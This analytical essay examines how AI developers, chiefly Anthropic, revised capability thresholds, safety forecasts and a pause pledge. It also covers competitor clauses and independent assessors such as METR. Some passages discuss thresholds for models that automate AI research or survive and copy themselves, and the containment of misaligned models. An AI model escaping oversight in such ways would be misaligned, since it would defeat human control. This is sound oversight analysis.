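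The institute's biology study collected conditional forecasts. Its median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if a model matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4% if companies and governments then added certain safeguards. Since o3 met the condition in 2025, the relevant forecast is now 1.5% or 0.4%, depending on the safeguards. But even at 1.5% a year, the expected wait for one such epidemic is about 67 years, so nobody will learn from epidemics alone which figure was right. Forecasters can be scored much sooner on intermediate steps, such as whether DNA suppliers catch test orders for dangerous sequences, or how many novices finish the next laboratory trial with a model's help.

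## Judging failed predictions and revised thresholds

When a forecast misses, or a developer rewrites a threshold as its models get close to it, outsiders want to know whether the developer has learned something or is avoiding an unwelcome result. Four questions help:

1. Did the testers run the test as the forecast described it?
2. If so, which assumption was wrong?
3. Does the repaired claim rule out more than the old one, less, or something different?
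4. Did the developer make the change before or after it knew the result?

Suppose a developer forecasts that its next model will score 70 to 74 on an exam, and the model scores 81. If the testers allowed twice as many attempts as the forecast specified, the score doesn't test the forecast. If they allowed the specified number, the forecast was false, and the developer could respond in several ways.

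| Repair | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| "The questions had leaked. On new questions, the model will score 70 to 74." | As much as before, and testers can check it at once |
| "We underestimated the new training method. The next model will score 84 to 88." | As much as before |
| "We should have said 70 to 84." | Less: 2.75 bits instead of 4.34 |
| "The forecast holds unless training has unexpected effects." | Nothing |

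All four repairs come after the result, so the score of 81 can't support any of them. But a second score of 81 on new questions would refute the excuse about the leak, whereas the excuse about unexpected effects is compatible with any score.

### Rules for rescuing a theory

Popper allowed scientists to save a theory by adding an assumption, but only if the addition made the theory more testable. His example of a bad addition came from physicists who believed that light travels through an invisible "ether". When an experiment failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, they proposed that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Popper later conceded that he had misjudged this example, because a different experiment could test the shrinking.

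He also allowed scientists to change their definitions, as long as they then examined the altered theory as if it were new. By this rule, a developer that redefines "automated research" after testing a model has to judge the model again rather than carry over the old verdict.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who worked alongside Popper in London, argued in 1970 that we should judge a series of changes to a theory rather than each change alone. He imagined an astronomer whose planet strays from its predicted path. The astronomer blames an unseen planet, then a dust cloud that hides it, then a magnetic field that disrupted the satellite sent to find the cloud. Lakatos called a series of changes progressive if each one predicts something new and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise. The astronomer's series is degenerating because none of its new predictions succeeds.

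Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos set no time limit for giving up on a degenerating series. The series might recover next year, so its defenders can always ask for more patience. A developer that repairs a claim can meet this objection by setting a deadline at the same time, such as "if the new test hasn't separated dangerous models from harmless ones by December 2027, we will drop it."

### Credit for a near miss

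The American psychologist Paul Meehl asked in 1990 when a theory deserves defending after a failed prediction. He thought it needed "money in the bank", meaning earlier predictions that were risky and came true, or nearly did. He offered a rough index for scoring each prediction:

(1 − *I*/*S*) × (1 − *D*/*S*)

Here *S* is the range of results possible beforehand, *I* is the range the prediction allows, and *D* is how far the result falls outside *I*. If a model scores 76 on an exam with 101 possible scores, the forecast "70 to 74" gets about 0.93 and "above 50" gets about 0.50, even though only "above 50" was right.

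Choosing a wide *S* can easily inflate the index. On a scale from 0 to 100, *AI 2027*'s forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified gets about 0.9, although the best model reached only 74.5%. A near miss should count in a forecast's favor only if the obvious rival forecasts would have missed by more. Here, the best score was already 72% when the forecasters wrote, so a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 points instead of 10.5.

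### What changes when a threshold moves

Moving a threshold changes the claims and promises that depend on it, even though no result can show the threshold itself to be false. If a developer raises a threshold, "our model is below the threshold" becomes a weaker claim, because fewer abilities would contradict it. "Our model has crossed the threshold" becomes a stronger claim, and the promise to add safeguards above the threshold covers fewer models. The claim that a model is below the threshold usually needs the closest scrutiny, because a company that makes it can carry on without extra safeguards.

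Anthropic's policy is the best case to study because the company has revised it eight times since September 2023 and recorded its reasons. In October 2024 Anthropic reported four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version, including weak elicitation in some evaluations and finishing its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months because, Anthropic said, the shorter one had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. That may be true, but a three-day delay is little reason to double the interval, and models can improve a great deal in six months.

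The old policy had also required a sixfold buffer, so that if a model passed the tests, its effective scale could grow six times before it reached the threshold. Anthropic hadn't designed its tests in one field to show this, and it concluded that nobody could predict such a buffer with confidence. It replaced the number with a requirement for informal forecasts. The new rule requires less, but no test could have provided the precision needed to meet the old one.

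In the remaining shortfall, Anthropic had replaced the tasks named in its policy with ones it thought better, without amending the policy first. The new policy no longer named tests in advance. So at least three of the four repairs gave the company more freedom, and it made all four after falling short. In its favour, Anthropic found and published these shortfalls itself.

### Two thresholds rewritten

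The threshold for automated AI research has changed the most.

| Version | When a model or company is over the line | Effect on "we are below the line" |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | A model can do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. A higher level requires a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. | Starting point |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. | Rules out less, because the lower level has gone |
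| 3.1 (April 2026) | As before, but the doubling must be in AI progress and not in researchers' productivity. | More definite, but rules out less than the alternative reading |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic observes or expects a doubling, with signs of further acceleration, or its models could replace all its researchers. | Something different |

The July version counts expected progress, which adds a way to cross the threshold, but it excludes steady progress. Its baseline comes from Anthropic's own expectations and experience, which are harder for outsiders to check than the public record from 2018 to 2024 that version 3.0 used.

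The timing of the revisions invites suspicion. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the junior-researcher level, but that this was getting harder to show. Crossing that level would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had contained the risk from misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the level. METR later thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed even the revised threshold by 15 July, a week after the July version took effect.

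There is also evidence that the threshold needed revising. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May, it objected that the argument overlooked a substantial speed-up before full automation. It also thought that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic had framed it. The Indian Express reported that by October, progress at Anthropic was almost twice as fast as before, although human researchers still controlled the work. METR had identified the faulty assumption in advance. A threshold based only on replacing junior researchers could also have missed this acceleration, so it made sense to add one based on speed, but Anthropic could have done that without removing the lower level.

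Anthropic's revisions to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons made it easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May, version 3.3 lowered the level of damage to one comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but required the model to substitute for a world-leading specialist throughout the process.

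A model that significantly helped such a team with a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but couldn't replace a world-leading specialist, would cross only the February line. A model that replaced the specialist for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 would cross only the May line. Saying that a model is below one line therefore doesn't imply that it is below the other, just as neither of Popper's laws, that planets' orbits are circles and that all orbits are ellipses, implies the other. The May version is easier to test because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps it, describes the team's budget and training and compares the model's help with what the best AI models of 2023 could offer.

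Version 3.0 also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons, along with a passage on cyberattacks that had promised continued assessment but set no threshold. GovAI points out that Anthropic gave no explanation, and suggests the company may have decided these risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. The policy now has no threshold in any of these areas.

### The pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if Anthropic couldn't provide the stronger safeguards a model needed, even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model from users or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place. Evidence that Anthropic had trained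 such a model without that security would have shown that it broke its commitment.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | What the new promise requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without the required safeguards | Pause | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if its competitors have strong safeguards | Less |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Higher standards, mostly undefined | Recommendations to the industry, and public goals that Anthropic grades | Something different |
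| Reports on risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | An overall risk report every three to six months, including some unreleased models | More |
| A competitor's better safeguard | No stated duty | A significant effort to match it if the cost is comparable | More |

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had turned out more ambiguous than it expected, governments had acted slowly, and no company could meet the highest security standards alone. On security, it cited the research organisation RAND's judgement that protection against the most capable states was not yet possible. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher standards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

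Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is a prediction about a situation that Anthropic acknowledged had not yet arisen. The evidence since then is mixed. In September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, which suggests that competitors may be more willing to cooperate than Anthropic had feared, although supporting a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. Anthropic itself later put off its next training run by at least six weeks, so dropping the pledge didn't stop it from delaying.

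GovAI's analysts were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use an escape clause, or drop it openly. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also noted that the old policy created a perverse incentive, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to stop. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic would be evaluating itself.

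Critics were more concerned about the people who had relied on the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it broke the promise in practice, but argued that it had still gone back on its word and made future agreements harder to trust. In a follow-up post, thezvi called the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. That goes slightly too far, since a missed risk report would be a clear breach. But the new text rules out much less on whether Anthropic would stop, which was the question that mattered most to outsiders.

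### Weighing the timing

Lakatos thought that a theory could also get support from facts already known when it was proposed. Astronomers knew about the oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, but he hadn't adjusted his theory to fit it. A repair should be judged by whether someone chose it to suit the result. Outsiders can't see that, so they have to use dates and later behaviour as clues.

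Some invented numbers show how the clues combine. Suppose we start with a 20% probability that a developer is evading its threshold. The developer then loosens the threshold just as its models get close, which we think an evader is three times as likely to do as a learner. The probability rises to 43%. Nine months later, the developer announces that it has crossed the new threshold, although the evidence didn't force it to. If a learner is four times as likely as an evader to do that, the probability falls to 16%.

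Anthropic's history roughly follows this pattern. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) summarizes, in Swedish, a Financial Times report that the company put part of its policy into effect shortly before its stock market listing, amid criticism from the Future of Life Institute. If Anthropic had only wanted to avoid attention, it would probably have waited.

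How much this reassures us depends on what the announcement obliged the company to do. Under the old policy, crossing the top research threshold would have required security against state-level attackers, and possibly a pause. Under the new one, it mostly leads to research projects, monitoring and reports. A company trying to evade its commitments would be more willing to admit a crossing that requires little of it, and some investors may even like to hear that its research is accelerating. Announcing a crossing is therefore weaker evidence of honesty under the new policy, because it is easier to do.

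### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's old pledge had an exception from the start. The other two companies have written similar clauses.

| Policy | When the clause applies | What the company may do | What it promised to do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless competitor is likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions | Not applicable outside such an emergency |
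| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards | Press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other companies don't adopt similar measures | Decide not to adopt its own | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully adding to the risk, and stay more protective |

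These clauses change what the company must do once a model has crossed a capability threshold, but they don't move the threshold itself. It is easiest to hold OpenAI to its clause, because the company has promised to announce any use of it. Anthropic's current policy works in the opposite direction. GovAI explains that the company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

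OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also rewritten their thresholds. In 2023, one of OpenAI's examples of Critical ability was a model that could, by itself, find and confirm a way to double training efficiency. The 2025 version requires a superhuman research scientist or a sustained fivefold speed-up, so saying that a model is below Critical now rules out less, although the speed-up is easier to measure. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address persuasion through its usage rules.

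Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, gave a tripling of algorithmic progress as an example of its lower threshold for research. The next version replaced this with progress "substantially" faster than historical rates. The new wording may cover smaller accelerations, but outsiders can't tell which ones. A clause about competitors doesn't show that competition caused any of these changes, because a company might also rewrite a threshold it found to be badly designed.

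### Why early thresholds are often wrong

The first thresholds described systems that didn't exist yet. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated the ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards on a model. A year later, the company concluded that the level of ability it had chosen didn't justify the stronger safeguards, and made it a trigger for further tests instead. It had picked that level partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the danger.

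Its 2025 policy treated a model's failure at a wide range of two-to-eight-hour programming tasks as enough to rule out both research thresholds. This test was sensible for weak models, but by early 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks about half the time, so the test could no longer rule anything out. A company that had permanently used this test as its danger threshold would have applied its strictest safeguards well before AI took over research.

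A threshold can also be too high, which may let a dangerous model through. That is a worse error than setting it too low, which delays useful products. So a developer should need better evidence to raise a threshold than to lower one. The developer should also keep reporting results against the old threshold for a while, as statistical agencies do when they change how they measure inflation. If Anthropic had continued to state whether each model could do a junior researcher's work, readers could have judged what the February rewrite changed.

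### Records that separate learning from evasion

Medical researchers register a trial before it begins, naming the main outcome and the planned analysis. They can amend the plan, but the registry keeps every dated version. Some psychology journals accept a study based on its plan, before anyone has results. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found that 44% of such studies supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. This large gap may arise partly because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas.

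A developer can register a forecast while keeping it secret. It adds random text to the file containing the forecast so that nobody can guess the contents, runs the file through a program that produces a short code called a hash, and publishes the hash with the date. When the developer later releases the file, anyone can check that it produces the same hash, since changing even a comma would produce a different one. Anthropic could have done this with the forecasts it withheld from METR's published assessment.

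Registration fails if the developer can choose which forecasts to reveal. A developer that secretly registers 20 forecasts, each covering a different five of the 101 possible scores, is almost certain to have one that is right. The developer therefore has to number its forecasts and reveal them all on a fixed date.

Dated version histories help only if they include the important changes. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, and recorded the change in the changelog but not in its website's summary of that version. Less than two months later, the company released its first model under the third level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had done so without meeting the earlier requirement.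 Anthropic replied that a marked-up copy linked from the web page showed the changes. A better history would list on its first page every promise that a new version removes.

Developers should also publish what would count as failure. Anthropic's archive of former safety goals keeps the original wording, target date and stated confidence beside the result, so readers can check how the company graded itself. But some of its goals could hardly fail, such as one to "launch" ambitious security projects, which a company can do by announcing them. Anthropic met that goal in April 2026 and replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which fits Popper's preference for revisions that make a claim easier to test.

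### Whether anyone else can get the same result

In 2019, the US National Academies distinguished between reproducing a result, which means getting the same answer from the same data and methods, and replicating it, which means getting a consistent answer from new data. A standard for capability tests would need both. A developer has to keep the exact model, prompts, tools, transcripts and grading instructions, and record the number of attempts, so that others can reproduce a result. The developer also has to give them access to the model so that they can replicate it, which becomes impossible once the developer retires the model and deletes the weights.

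Reviewers also need to say which version of a claim they judged. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the February report. METR also published a review of the report as it stood on 27 April, and explained the differences. Without both reviews, Anthropic could have answered a criticism by quoting text it had added afterwards.

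Secrecy is harder to deal with. METR's autumn assessment drew on internal data, so nobody else could repeat its analysis. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German republication of the assessment, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on the removed material. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

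Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but a second assessor with the same access could check METR's calculations without publishing the details.

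### Assessors inside the companies

People with inside access to an AI lab can reach a different conclusion about whether progress has sped up. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could still argue that it hadn't, apart from a single jump. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

Both companies have since agreed to more permanent arrangements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named four organisations, each with an agreed scope: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

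An assessor's right to publish an unwelcome conclusion matters more than the right to publish every number. If an assessor can write "the developer changed this test after seeing the score", readers learn something important even without the score. A delay can do more harm than a redaction, because a warning delayed three months may come after the model's release. The agreements would be stronger if they capped delays at a few weeks and allowed none for a finding that a model had crossed a threshold.

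The companies still choose their assessors and could decline to renew the agreements. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. An assessor that depends on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it. Each agreement could require the company to explain publicly any decision to end it early, and could let the departing assessor publish a final report.
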